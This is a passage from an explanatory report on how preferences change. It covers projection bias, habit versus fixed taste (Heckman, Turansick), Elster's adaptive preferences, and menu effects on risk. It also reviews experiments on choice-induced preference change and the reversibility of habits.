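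The clearest evidence concerns hunger. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Loewenstein and colleagues review, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon and 56 per cent for after lunch. Among those who had just eaten lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. Present hunger thus raised the share of unhealthy choices by 36 and 30 percentage points, more than expected hunger did (22 and 16 points). It is reasonable to order a chocolate bar for a time when one will be hungry, but present hunger should make no difference to a snack that is a week away.

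Owning something can also change how much a person values it, and people underestimate this too. Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug, told them they would soon receive one, and asked them to predict the price at which they would sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University the average prediction was $3.73. Once the same students had the mug, they asked for $5.40 on average, and students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. The two groups had only 14 and 13 members, but a larger pair at the University of Pittsburgh gave a similar result, with an average prediction of $3.27 and average selling prices of $4.56 and $4.98. Inexperience can hardly explain such mistakes, because everyone has been hungry and has owned things.

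The evidence on slow changes is weaker. One well-known study found that lottery winners reported almost the same happiness as people who hadn't won. But researchers can't assign lottery wins in a laboratory, and a winner may mean something different by "7 out of 10" than before the win. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems and still conclude that people often fail to foresee how far they will adapt.

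Projection bias gives a different account of addiction from Becker and Murphy's. People start because they underestimate both the harm and the craving that will follow. A smoker with a strong craving expects to feel that way forever and sees no point in quitting. When the craving is weak, the same smoker expects quitting to be easy, tries it, and fails.

### A changed taste or a different person

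All these models assume that past consumption affects present wants, but heavy users may have liked the product all along, as may shoppers who keep buying one brand. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls persistence true state dependence when the earlier experience changed people or their circumstances, and spurious state dependence when the persistence comes from differences between people that the researcher can't see.

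Such differences can look like a strong habit. Suppose that half of all shoppers buy a certain brand with probability 0.9 every week, the other half buy it with probability 0.1, and no purchase affects a later one. Among shoppers who bought the brand last week, 82 per cent will buy it this week, compared with 18 per cent of those who didn't. A researcher might mistake this gap of 64 percentage points for the effect of habit.

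Heckman explains the problem with urns. Each person draws a ball every period, and the event happens if the ball is red. If people start with different shares of red balls in their urns, past draws predict future ones without affecting them. If everyone starts with the same share and each red draw adds more red balls, past draws affect future ones. In another version, someone replaces some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws then help predict future ones for a while, as they would if people had moods that lasted some weeks.

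Distinguishing habit from permanent taste requires following the same people over time. A researcher can then test whether a person is more likely to buy a brand after buying it than after not buying it. In a regression, this means giving each person their own intercept, so that only departures from the person's usual behaviour count as evidence of habit. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) applies the idea to households choosing among four brands. In its model, a household picks the brand with the highest sum of its permanent taste for the brand, a bonus if it bought that brand last time, which measures habit, and a random element.

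Separate intercepts don't account for lasting moods, and the results can depend on how a researcher treats those moods. Heckman found that among married women past the childbearing years, past work made present work more likely, even after allowing for very general differences between the women. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. A later study by Hyslop, discussed in *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, allowed unobserved influences on employment to persist from one period to the next. This substantially reduced the estimated importance of permanent differences between women, which most researchers had previously thought very large.

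Even when past experience truly affects later choices, it may not have changed preferences. Heckman's definition of such an effect also covers changes in prices and constraints. A woman who has worked for five years may earn more as a result, and so work more without liking work any better. In shopping data, *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) shows that a model of habit is equivalent to a model in which changing brands has a cost, provided the cost depends only on the brand the shopper changes to. The same purchases could come from someone who has grown fond of a brand or from someone who doesn't want to make the effort to compare labels.

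### Making the first choice for people

If the experimenter decides who consumes a good first, people who already liked it can't select themselves into the group that has consumed it. Chesterley (2015) did this with chocolate in *Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. The idea was that one piece might put a person into a temporary "hot" state of wanting more, especially if they were trying to resist.

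Chesterley had 148 students come to the laboratory at three in the afternoon so that they would be about equally hungry. Each received a container with about 65 grams of very small chocolates. Chesterley asked a randomly chosen group, but not the others, to eat one straight away. Everyone could then eat as many as they wanted while doing tasks on a computer. Afterward, Chesterley collected the containers to find out how much each person had eaten.

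In the whole sample the first chocolate had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.633). Among the 52 students who were on a diet, those who had to eat one ate 8.92 grams more than those who didn't, or about half of the average total of 19.08 grams. This difference was significant at the 5 per cent level after adjusting for time at the computer, gender and liking for chocolate (*p* = 0.023), but not without those adjustments (*p* = 0.082). A direct test of whether dieters responded more strongly than non-dieters found no significant difference. Chesterley had predicted an effect in dieters, which makes a fluke less likely, but calls the result more suggestive than conclusive. That seems right, since an effect that appears in one subgroup but not overall often disappears in a larger study.

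It is also unclear what changed in the dieters, if anything did. They may have wanted chocolate more, or they may have felt that the day's diet was already broken, which removes a reason to abstain without making chocolate more attractive. They probably didn't become more impatient, because the first chocolate made students slightly more willing to wait a week for a larger payment.

### What choices alone can reveal

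Researchers usually can't decide what people consume first, but they may be able to observe what people choose from different menus. In *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, Turansick (2025) works out what such observations can establish. He uses "consumption dependence" for what this report calls state-dependent change, where today's preference depends on yesterday's choice. He uses "state dependence" for dependence on conditions that the person's choices don't affect, such as the weather. His model uses the person's earlier ranking to stand in for these conditions, so "state dependence" also covers lasting differences between people, which Heckman calls spurious.

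The model has two periods and a large population. Each person begins with a ranking and picks the item they rank highest on the first menu. That choice and the old ranking together determine the probability of each possible new ranking. The person then uses their new ranking to pick the best item on the second menu. The researcher sees only how often each pair of choices occurs for each pair of menus.

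Choices from a single pair of menus may not reveal whether experience changed people's preferences. Suppose that half the population picks a raincoat over a T-shirt on Monday, and that everyone repeats their choice on Tuesday. Whatever people wear on Monday might become their favourite, or half of them might live in a city where it always rains and the others in one where it never does. Turansick shows that both explanations lead to exactly the same choice frequencies.

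Varying the first menu can separate the effect of consumption from fixed differences in taste. Suppose half of a population ranks coffee above tea above water, the other half has the reverse ranking, and nobody's ranking ever changes. If the first menu is coffee or tea, the people who pick tea are the water lovers, and they will pick tea over coffee again the next day. If the first menu is tea or water, the coffee lovers pick tea, and the next day they will pick coffee over tea. If second-day choices depended only on what people drank on the first day, both groups of tea drinkers would choose alike. Turansick's condition for pure consumption dependence is that, among people who made the same first choice, second choices don't depend on what else was on the first menu. Pure consumption dependence can produce a set of data if and only if the data meet this condition and two more general ones.

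The model is less helpful for telling whether people look ahead. Suppose someone wants coffee one day and tea the other, preferably coffee first. They have coffee today if both will be available tomorrow, but tea today if only coffee will be. This reveals foresight because the first choice depends on the second menu. But Turansick proves that if first choices don't vary with the second menu, a short-sighted population could produce any behaviour that a foresighted one could. Many standard datasets report second choices as probabilities given the first choice and the first menu, which presupposes that first choices don't vary in this way. Such data can't distinguish Pollak's short-sighted consumers from Becker and Murphy's foresighted ones. Becker and Murphy's test avoids the problem because it measures how people respond now to a change in the future price.

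Turansick's model also leaves out any effect of options that a person saw and didn't take. It excludes, for example, people who resist cake on Monday and are too worn down to resist it on Tuesday. This exclusion matters in the drinks example. The people who picked tea over water and then switched to coffee may have preferred coffee all along, or a day without coffee on the menu may have made them want it, which would be a possibility-dependent change. To find out which, a researcher would have to know how they ranked coffee and tea before the first menu.

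## How the available options change preferences

Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit what is available, like the fox's opinion that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and counteradaptive when it shifts towards something out of reach. The people in Turansick's drinks example formed a counteradaptive preference if they came to want coffee because it was missing from the first menu.

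### Sour grapes and forbidden fruit

Suppose an alternative *x* is in the feasible set *F* but not in a smaller set *F*′, and the agent's state is the same in both cases. The agent's preferences are adaptive if *x* ranks lower against the remaining alternatives under *F*′ than under *F*, and counteradaptive if it ranks higher. The farm worker who grew 3 units fonder of home because the road closed had adaptive preferences, while a worker who grew restless because of the closure would have had counteradaptive ones.

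Elster's example of a counteradaptive preference is a person who prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London. Mongin objected that only the person's location changes, not their options. To change the options, suppose a rail strike stops the trains to London, and a Parisian who rarely thought about the city longs for it until the trains are running again. In that case, losing the option caused the longing, and getting the option back ended it.

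Elster says nobody could choose to have preferences like these, so he attributes them to a perverse drive. But he adds in a footnote that they may be useful in a larger sense, since a target that keeps moving gives people a reason to keep trying.

### How adaptation differs from its neighbours

Elster compares adaptive preferences with five things that have similar causes or effects: learning, precommitment, manipulation, character planning and wishful thinking. Learning tends to last even when the old circumstances return.

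In precommitment, a person restricts their own options because of what they already want. A gambler who asks every casino in town to ban him is an example. In adaptation, by contrast, the restriction causes the preference. Elster points out that precommitment can turn into adaptation. If the gambler later finds cards dull only because no casino will let him in, the ban has started to shape what he wants. Elster says some couples refuse to marry for a similar reason. They want to be sure that they don't love each other just because leaving is difficult.

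Manipulation requires someone else who intends the change. A government that censors all news from abroad so that nobody will want to emigrate is manipulating its citizens. If the citizens lose interest in emigrating simply because the border is closed, they have adapted. Elster discusses how the subjects of ancient rulers often glorified them. This was convenient for the rulers, but he thinks it arose because the subjects could not have borne constant frustration. He also doubts that rulers can produce such attitudes on purpose. That seems too strong, given how much advertisers achieve, but the distinction between manipulation and adaptation doesn't depend on it.

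A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately learn to want only what they can get. Elster calls this character planning. It starts from a desire about one's own desires, while adaptation happens without the person noticing. The results can also differ, because adaptation tends to go further than necessary and usually works by making people think less of the options they can't have, whereas planning aims to make them value the available ones more. Someone in a disappointing marriage might adapt by dwelling on the faults of the people who turned them down, or might deliberately learn to appreciate their spouse. But Elster concedes that in general we can tell the two apart only by how the preference came about.

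Wishful thinking changes a person's beliefs about their situation but not their values. Elster imagines an employee who misses a promotion. If the employee concludes that the bosses are afraid of such an able person, that is wishful thinking, but if they conclude that the top job isn't worth having, their preferences have adapted. The fox is therefore a doubtful example of adaptation. In the French version of the fable, it falsely believes the grapes are too green. It may like ripe grapes as much as ever, in which case only a derived preference has changed.

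The difference affects how one explains why American soldiers in the Second World War were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions gave soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers with little chance of promotion may instead have stopped wanting it, and that better chances released others from this adaptation. Researchers can't decide between the two explanations from frustration figures alone. They would also have to ask soldiers how likely they thought promotion was and how much they wanted it.

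### Elster's condition for autonomous preferences

Elster says he can't define an autonomous want, but he offers some partial tests. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows they are also free not to, then a lack of alternatives can't have produced the want. If a person wants many things they can't have, they probably don't limit their wants to the available options. His more formal test compares how a person ranks options when different sets of options are available.

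Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be a person's rankings when the feasible sets are *F*₁ and *F*₂. The condition rules out any pair *x*, *y* where *x* is strictly better than *y* in *R*₁ and *y* is strictly better than *x* in *R*₂. Here *x* and *y* can be any alternatives in *X*, including ones in neither feasible set.

The condition allows a strict preference to become indifference, because a person who has lost two options no longer needs to distinguish between them. It also allows indifference to become a strict preference, because a person who has gained two options may have to choose between them. It doesn't allow a strict preference to reverse. For example, a labourer who moves to the city may stop caring which kind of farming is best, but if he begins to prefer the mechanised farming he used to rank last, he violates the condition. Elster sees no good reason for such a change, since adjusting to city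 life doesn't require it.

Elster's main illustration is a person who, while free, would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, where being a civilian is impossible, the same person might prefer being a guard to being a civilian, and being a civilian to being a prisoner.

| Pair | Preferred when all three are possible | Preferred when only prisoner and guard are possible | Allowed? |
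|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or prisoner | Civilian | Civilian | Yes |
| Civilian or guard | Civilian | Guard | No |
| Prisoner or guard | Prisoner | Guard | No |

If the prisoner had instead become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would call it a "truly Stoic mastery of self". Here the condition allows four of the 13 possible rankings of three alternatives, counting those with ties. The person can keep the original ranking, tie the top two, tie the bottom two, or become indifferent among all three.

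The example doesn't show that the options caused the reversal, because the prisoner is also hungry and afraid. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people who have just learned they will be sent to the camp but haven't yet arrived. Passing the test doesn't prove that a preference is autonomous either. A prisoner could drift into indifference without deciding to, and his preference between any two options would not reverse.

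A more serious problem appears when *X* contains many similar alternatives. The farm worker needed an extra £20 a week to find the city as good as the country. Suppose that closing the road raises this only to £21. Before the closure, the worker preferred a city job paying £20.50 more to staying, but afterwards prefers to stay, which is a strict reversal. If *X* includes a job at every wage, and the worker always prefers more money, the condition rules out even the smallest change in how much the worker values the city. Elster meant to allow people to think somewhat better of what they can get, but his condition does so only if the list of alternatives is short, like the three lives in the camp, and it doesn't specify how short.

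### Options open now, open before and believed open

Suppose a hospital has one day-shift post, and a night nurse has stopped wanting it. The nurse's options could have caused this in at least three ways.

Suppose a nurse has lost interest in a post. The post may be filled at present, and the nurse might want it again on the day it falls vacant. Or it may have been vacant for months, and the nurse may know this but have lost interest during the years when it was filled, in which case past options are the cause. Or a colleague may have told the nurse, wrongly, that the post is filled, and the nurse believes it. Changing one thing at a time can separate these cases. If the hospital vacates the post without telling anyone, a preference that depends only on beliefs will stay the same. If the hospital then announces the vacancy and the nurse still doesn't want the post, past options or the experience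 of night work must be responsible.

A person's actual options limit what the person can do, whether or not the person knows about them. These options can affect what the person wants only if the person notices them or believes they exist. This is why Elster's test of freedom requires people to know that they could do otherwise.

Past options can also interfere with experiments. Chen, Golman and Somerville (*Menu-dependent risk attitudes*, 2024) warn that someone who has just seen a menu with a wide range of prizes may not fully adjust to a narrower one. They cite an earlier experiment by Somerville that found this carry-over in choices without risk. A researcher who shows the same person many menus may therefore be measuring the combined effect of present and past options.

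### When a stable preference produces different choices

People can choose differently when the available options change, without any change in what they value. Amartya Sen's example is a guest who thinks it rude to take the last apple. The guest takes an apple if there are two in the basket, but not if there is only one.

The guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Economists would say that this violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies that if someone picks *a* when *b* is available, adding a third option shouldn't make them pick *b*. The violation disappears if we describe the options more fully. Whatever the basket contains, the guest prefers taking one of several apples to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple.

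One can always explain away a switch by redescribing the alternatives, as the discussion of the farm worker showed. The redescription is useful here because it predicts other behaviour. A guest who refuses the last apple out of politeness should also leave the last slice of cake, and should accept the apple if the host says there are more in the kitchen. A guest who had adapted, as the fox does, would no longer care for apples and might refuse even if there were more. The polite guest's behaviour would also change as soon as the basket was refilled, while a lasting shift in ranking would remain.

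A menu can also provide information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the person believes about the acquaintance, though not about the tea, and this changes a derived preference about where to spend the afternoon.

### A safe option that few people take

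*Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2024) proposes that risk is easier to bear when it is unavoidable, so people become more cautious when a safer option is available, even if they don't take it. In the model, the safest option on the menu, *r*, determines the utility function *u*ᵣ with which the person evaluates every option. The safer *r* is, the more concave *u*ᵣ becomes, so the utility added by extra money shrinks faster and the person is more averse to risk.

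Suppose lottery S pays $250 or $200 and lottery R pays $500 or $50, each with a 50 per cent chance. Someone who maximises expected money prefers R, which pays $275 on average, compared with $225 for S. Now add a sure payment of $210, and suppose this leads the person to value each prize at the square root of its dollar amount. S is then worth 14.98, R is worth 14.72 and the sure payment is worth 14.49. The person now chooses S over R because the sure payment was added, even though they don't choose the sure payment itself.

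In *Avoiding Risk in the Lab*, Lim and Ravaioli (2021) tested this with 55 volunteers at Columbia University. Each volunteer faced 120 menus of two or three lotteries in random order, and received the winnings from one randomly chosen decision. Each lottery had two equally likely prizes, which could be the same in the safest lotteries. The researchers compared choices from pairs like S and R with choices from the same pairs plus a very safe or very risky lottery.

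| Menu | Chose S | Chose R | Chose the added lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and R | 63.4% | 36.6% | – |
| S, R and a very safe lottery | 62.4% | 26.7% | 10.9% |
| S, R and a very risky lottery | 60.4% | 32.5% | 7.2% |

When the menu included the very safe lottery, the share choosing one of the safer lotteries rose from 63.4 to 73.3 per cent, a highly significant increase. With three other versions of the safe lottery, the share was between 73.9 and 75.8 per cent. The very risky lottery had no significant effect (*p* = 0.149).

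The rise of about 10 percentage points includes people who chose the very safe lottery, so it isn't direct evidence that an unchosen option affects choices. Better evidence comes from volunteers who switched between S and R without choosing the added lottery. When the added lottery was very safe, this happened in about 20 per cent of comparisons, and 71 per cent of these switches were from R to S, a net movement to S of about 8 percentage points. Random errors would produce about as many switches in each direction, as happened when the added lottery was very risky.

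*Essays in Decision Theory* (Lim, 2020) reports the same experiment person by person. When the very safe lottery was available, 69 per cent of volunteers became more risk averse and 9 per cent became less so. When the very risky lottery was available, 26 per cent became more risk averse and 47 per cent became less so, which suggests that a risky option may have an effect that a sample of 55 was too small to detect. Lim and Ravaioli also mention a study by Kroll and Vogt in which adding a riskier lottery did make people less risk averse.

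Newer evidence favours the view that risky options matter little. In a well-powered experiment, Chen, Golman and Somerville varied the top prize of a high-risk lottery that was a bad bet, and found no effect on people's willingness to take a different, moderate gamble instead of a safer one. *Safe options induce gender differences in risk attitudes* reports that making a safe option available had significant effects in two of three common measures of risk attitudes.

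None of these experiments shows a lasting change. Lim and Ravaioli's volunteers saw the menus in random order within a session of about 45 minutes, so any extra caution must have largely worn off when the safe lottery was no longer on the menu. Like Sen's guest, they may have had a constant wish, in their case not to look foolish for turning down a safe payment. If so, the menu changed what choosing R meant, while their values stayed the same.

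### Does giving something up make it less attractive?

Elster suggests that adaptive preferences may come from reducing "cognitive dissonance", the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. The best-known experiments on it began with Jack Brehm in 1956. In his method, the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Sharot and colleagues (2010) note that researchers have replicated this result, called the spreading of alternatives, many times.

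Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the method can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something that the first rating missed. Suppose someone's true liking for two posters is 6 and 8 out of 10, and each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. By chance, both posters get a 7. The researcher offers a choice between them because their ratings are equal, and the person takes the one they truly like more. When they rate the posters again, the chosen one gets 8 on average and the rejected one 6. The ratings have moved two points further apart, although the person's true liking for each poster hasn't changed.

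The same mistake affects experiments that use a second choice instead of a second rating. In one by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two of three items that they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item and the third. They picked the rejected item only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for children who hadn't made the first choice. The researchers took this as evidence that rejecting an item makes it less attractive. But if a child chooses item A over item B, only three strict rankings of A, B and the third item, C, agree with that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is above B in two of them, so if all rankings were equally common to begin with, children with stable preferences would pick B over C about 33 per cent of the time.

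Brehm's control group didn't solve the problem. Its members rated the items twice without choosing, so Brehm couldn't know which item they would have taken. Among the people who did choose, he dropped those who took the item they had rated lower. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) puts the share he dropped at 21 per cent. The people he dropped were the most likely to shift their ratings away from the item they had first rated higher, and similar people stayed in the control group.

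Comparing hard choices with easy ones doesn't help either. Dissonance theory predicts more spreading after a hard choice, but the objection also implies this, because an easy choice adds little information to the ratings. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times with true preferences held fixed, and found clear spreading after hard choices and almost none after easy ones.

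Chen and Risen also gave a general proof that the method produces spreading under weak assumptions. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the proof is wrong as stated, although a version of it can be recovered. One step assumes that if a person first rates one item two points above another, the average gap will be two points the next time. But an unusually high rating is often partly due to chance, so the gap will tend to shrink, and this can cancel out the spreading. This problem doesn't arise in the poster example, because the two posters start with equal ratings.

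### Experiments that correct for the problem

Chen and Risen's own experiments don't depend on the proof. They asked students to rank 15 art prints twice, and to choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of the students made the choice after the first ranking and half after the second. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so any spreading in the second group must come from what the choice reveals. The table gives the spreading, which is the number of ranks the chosen print moved up plus the number the rejected print moved down.

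| Experiment | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, small chance of receiving the chosen print | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 students, who expected to receive the chosen print | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The difference was far from significant in the first experiment and almost significant in the second (*p* = 0.06). Taken at face value, the second result means about half of the usual effect was real.

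Later studies that correct for this problem suggest that the effect is real but modest. Izuma and Murayama pooled the corrected studies available in 2013 and found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, according to *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021). *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a later meta-analysis, also concludes that there is an effect.

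Another approach is to mislead people about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Most people didn't notice. When they saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time for pairs shown without the trick, but only 56 per cent of the time for pairs shown with it. Because the trick determined which face participants thought they had chosen, the supposed choice couldn't have reflected a liking they already had. However, participants had also just given reasons for liking the other face, which may have contributed to the change.

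Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect when they used money and avoided deception. They first asked people to choose between a target lottery and another that was clearly better or clearly worse. Chance determined which, and therefore whether a sensible person took the target. Each person then made eight choices between targets and new lotteries. Among the 586 people who had always taken the better lottery in the first stage, those who had taken the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had turned them down picked them 6.02 times. The first choices were easy and should have caused no dissonance, so the result counts against the idea that any choice makes an option more attractive, but not against Brehm's idea that difficult choices do.

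All these experiments also differ from the fox's situation. In the tests with faces and lotteries, nobody lost an option, because the rejected item was available again in the next round. In the experiments with prints, the students lost the rejected print, but their personal state also changed, because they had made a decision and expected to own something. A change in their ratings could come from the loss, the decision or the expectation.

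Researchers could come closer with an experiment on failure that gives people a practice test, tells them at random that they did well or badly, and asks how happy a top score on a later test would make them. The feedback would change what people believed they could achieve, which is the kind of cause Elster had in mind, although hearing that one has failed is also unpleasant in itself. If those told they had done badly expected less happiness from a top score, they might have stopped caring about it, or they might only be talking it down. To find out which, the researchers could later give some people in both groups a top score and ask how happy they were. If both groups were equally happy, those who expected less happiness would have misjudged how success feels.

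## When a change can be undone and when it lasts

At the end of the experiment on failure, the researchers could tell everyone that the practice scores were random and ask again how much they wanted a top score. If the people told they had done badly now wanted it as much as everyone else, their change of preference was reversible. Elster suggests a similar test for the farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it, which is to send the labourer back to the country and see whether the old preference returns.

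### Learning and habituation

Elster distinguishes two processes that could have changed the labourer's mind. The labourer may have learned what city life is like, and going back to the farm won't erase that knowledge. Or the labourer may have got used to the city and become resigned to it, and will get used to the farm again after returning. Elster therefore treats a preference that lasts after the return to the farm as a sign of learning. He allows that the preference could still reverse if the labourer learned even more about the two places.

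If a personal state includes a person's history, nobody can restore the labourer's earlier state exactly, because the labourer will always have lived in the city. But someone can restore the surroundings, such as the farm, the work and the neighbours. The test then shows whether what remains of city life, such as memories, habits and skills, is enough to maintain the new preference in the old surroundings. If it is, the preference shows hysteresis, which means that it depends on past conditions as well as present ones, so restoring the old surroundings doesn't restore the old preference.

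Elster admits exceptions on both sides. Some addictions are irreversible, even though the craving doesn't come from learning more about the alternatives. People can also lose a learned preference without learning anything more. He gives no example of this, but forgetting is an obvious one. After twenty years back on the farm, the labourer may have forgotten what was so good about the city.

The test result is therefore evidence about the cause, not proof of it. Suppose an investigator begins by thinking that learning and habituation are equally likely, and expects the new preference to survive a year on the farm in 90 per cent of people who learned and 20 per cent of people who only got used to the city. If this labourer's preference survives the year, the probability of learning rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If the investigator waits only a month, when perhaps 70 per cent of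 the habituated people would still prefer the city, the same result raises the probability to just 56 per cent.

Repeating the move gives better evidence of whether a preference changed through learning or habituation. A person who learned about the city on the first visit has little left to learn on the second, so their preference should change once and then last. A person who adapts to wherever they live should change their preference with every move. In the earlier invented example, the worker's utility for city life minus their utility for country life was −2 in the country and +1 in the city, as long as the road was open. If the worker lives in the country, the city, the country and the city in turn, learning would produce −2, +1, +1, +1, and habituation would produce −2, +1, −2, +1.

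Elster imagines something close to this design, in which people are reared in the countryside every second year. He thinks they would make a better informed choice in the end, but would have "less character".

### Four outcomes of a round trip

Suppose the worker spends a year in the city and then goes home, with the road open throughout. An interviewer asks the worker four times about both places.

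| Outcome | Before leaving | After a year in the city | One month after returning | Three years after returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | −2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Slow return | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Partial return | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No return | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

After one month, the interviewer can't distinguish a slow return from a partial one. The difference appears only later, and even three years may be too short if the preference changes very slowly.

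In the case of partial return, the worker again ranks the country above the city, since −1 still means that the country is better. But the worker used to need an extra £20 a week to find the city as good as the country, and now needs only £10. Researchers who asked only "city or country?" would record a full return.

Even if the £20 came back, the worker could still be worse off than before. Suppose country life was worth 6 units to the worker before the trip and city life 4. If the worker comes home with a bad back, the figures might fall to 5 and 3. The gap is still 2, so the worker would make the same choices as before. But the worker would get less out of life in either place, and an observer couldn't detect this kind of loss from choices alone.

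The interviewer also needs a group of similar workers who never left, because preferences can change in three years for many other reasons. If the workers who stayed at home moved from −2 to −1 in that time, the effect of going away has fully worn off for a worker who left and is now at −1.

### Giving the options back

Testing whether a possibility-dependent change can be reversed requires restoring the feasible set, for example by reopening the road. In the invented example, a city worker with no way back was at +4, and one with an open road was at +1. If the first worker's figure falls to +1 once they hear that the road is open, the change was reversible.

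Elster lists reversibility among the defining features of adaptive preferences, so a worker who stayed at +4 would not fit his account. But the worker might have stayed there because they couldn't visit the village during the years the road was closed and lost touch with everyone in it. Opening the road would restore the options but not those relationships.

Elster says that when the options of someone with adaptive preferences change, the person may either readapt or be released from adaptation altogether. If they readapt, their preferences come to fit the new options as closely as they fitted the old ones. The labourer who ranked country life first while living in the country and ranks city life first after moving has readapted. If they are released, their preferences stop following what is available. The clearest sign is that their favourite alternative is now something they can't have.

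Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution. He imagines people in a pre-industrial society who prefer it to both industrial society and a more prosperous form of industrial society. After industrialisation, the same people rank the more prosperous form first, their actual society second and the old one last. If they had readapted, they would have ranked their actual society first. Elster stipulates these rankings for his argument, and presents them as a plausible story, not a finding about British workers.

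Elster also suggests a weaker sign of release for people whose favourite option is still available. If none of their strict preferences has reversed, we may conjecture that they are no longer adapting. He expects this sign to be of little use because few people plan their characters consciously enough to meet the condition.

Wanting something out of reach doesn't prove that someone has been released from adaptation either, because people with counteradaptive preferences also want what they don't have. Giving people what they say they want could distinguish the two. People whom industrialisation had released from adaptation would still rank the more prosperous society first after it arrived, while those with counteradaptive preferences would begin to prefer something else, perhaps the quiet of the old villages.

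It is unclear whether release lasts when the new options disappear. Elster has people say that they were happier before the "fancy new things" came but would be miserable without them now. This implies that a return to the old society wouldn't immediately restore the old contentment. But he doesn't say how long the misery would last, and people who lost the new goods permanently might readapt within a few years.

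### How fast a habit fades

Because the habit stock loses a fixed share *d* each period, one can calculate how slow a slow return is. If a person stops consuming, a fraction (1 − *d*)ⁿ of the stock remains after *n* periods. Setting this equal to one half gives the half-life:

*n* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *d*)

| Share of the stock that fades each period | Half-life in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 |
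| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.02 | 34.3 |

These half-lives apply only to people who abstain. Most people go on consuming after the old conditions return, and what they consume adds to the stock. The office worker in the coffee example had settled at four cups a day with a stock of 8, and half of the stock faded every week. Suppose a month of special offers raises the stock to 12. When the normal price returns, the worker drinks 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 5 cups a day, so the next week's stock is 6 + 5 = 11, and the stocks after that are 10.25 and 9.69. The excess over 8 shrinks by only a quarter each week, from 4 to 3, 2.25 and 1.69. Its half-life is therefore 2.4 weeks, compared with one week for the stock of someone who abstains.

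If each unit of stock makes a short-sighted person consume *k* more units, the excess is multiplied by 1 − *d* + *k* each period. With *d* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, its half-life is 13.5 periods, compared with 6.6 when *k* = 0. If *k* equals *d*, the excess does not shrink.

A person can also have several habits that fade at different speeds, as in von Weizsäcker's model, which includes several tastes. Suppose a worker spends a year in the city and forms two equally strong attachments, one to the noise and one to the friends made there. After the worker goes home, the first loses half of its remaining strength every month and the second loses 2 per cent. Their combined strength falls to 47 per cent of its original level after five months, but only to 41 per cent after ten. An investigator who plotted these figures would probably call this a partial return, although both attachments will eventually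 disappear.

### Thresholds

A change can be permanent in a model of this kind only if consumption can settle at two or more levels. For example, an office employee might smoke only in the four breaks of the working day, and at most one cigarette in each. Half of the stock *S* fades each week, and at the normal price the employee wants an average of *S* − 2 cigarettes a day, or none if *S* is below 2.

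If the stock is exactly 4, the employee smokes two cigarettes a day, which replace the two units that fade. If it is below 4, the employee smokes too little to maintain it and eventually stops. If it is above 4, smoking increases until the employee smokes during all four breaks and the stock reaches 8. The two stable levels are therefore no cigarettes and four a day, and a stock of 4 is the threshold between them.

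Suppose someone who has never smoked gets a discount on cigarettes. While it lasts, they want *S* + 1 cigarettes a day instead of *S* − 2. So they smoke 1 a day in the first week, 2 in the second and, if the discount continues, 3.5 in the third.

| Length of the discount | Stock when the normal price returns | Cigarettes a day in the next four weeks | Level at which smoking settles |
|---|---|---|---|
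| Two weeks | 2.50 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Three weeks | 4.75 | 2.75, 3.13, 3.69, 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the price returns to where it started, and the rule that turns the stock into a wish for cigarettes stays the same. But a change that would have faded within two weeks lasts if cigarettes stay cheap for one more week.

Restoring the old price doesn't help the established smoker, but two weeks without cigarettes would. That reduces the stock from 8 to 2, and at that level the smoker no longer wants to smoke. A lasting change can therefore sometimes be undone by a stronger measure.

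### Causes and durations together

Both kinds of cause can produce both reversible and lasting changes.

| Cause of the change | The old preference returns with the old circumstances | The new preference lasts |
|---|---|---|
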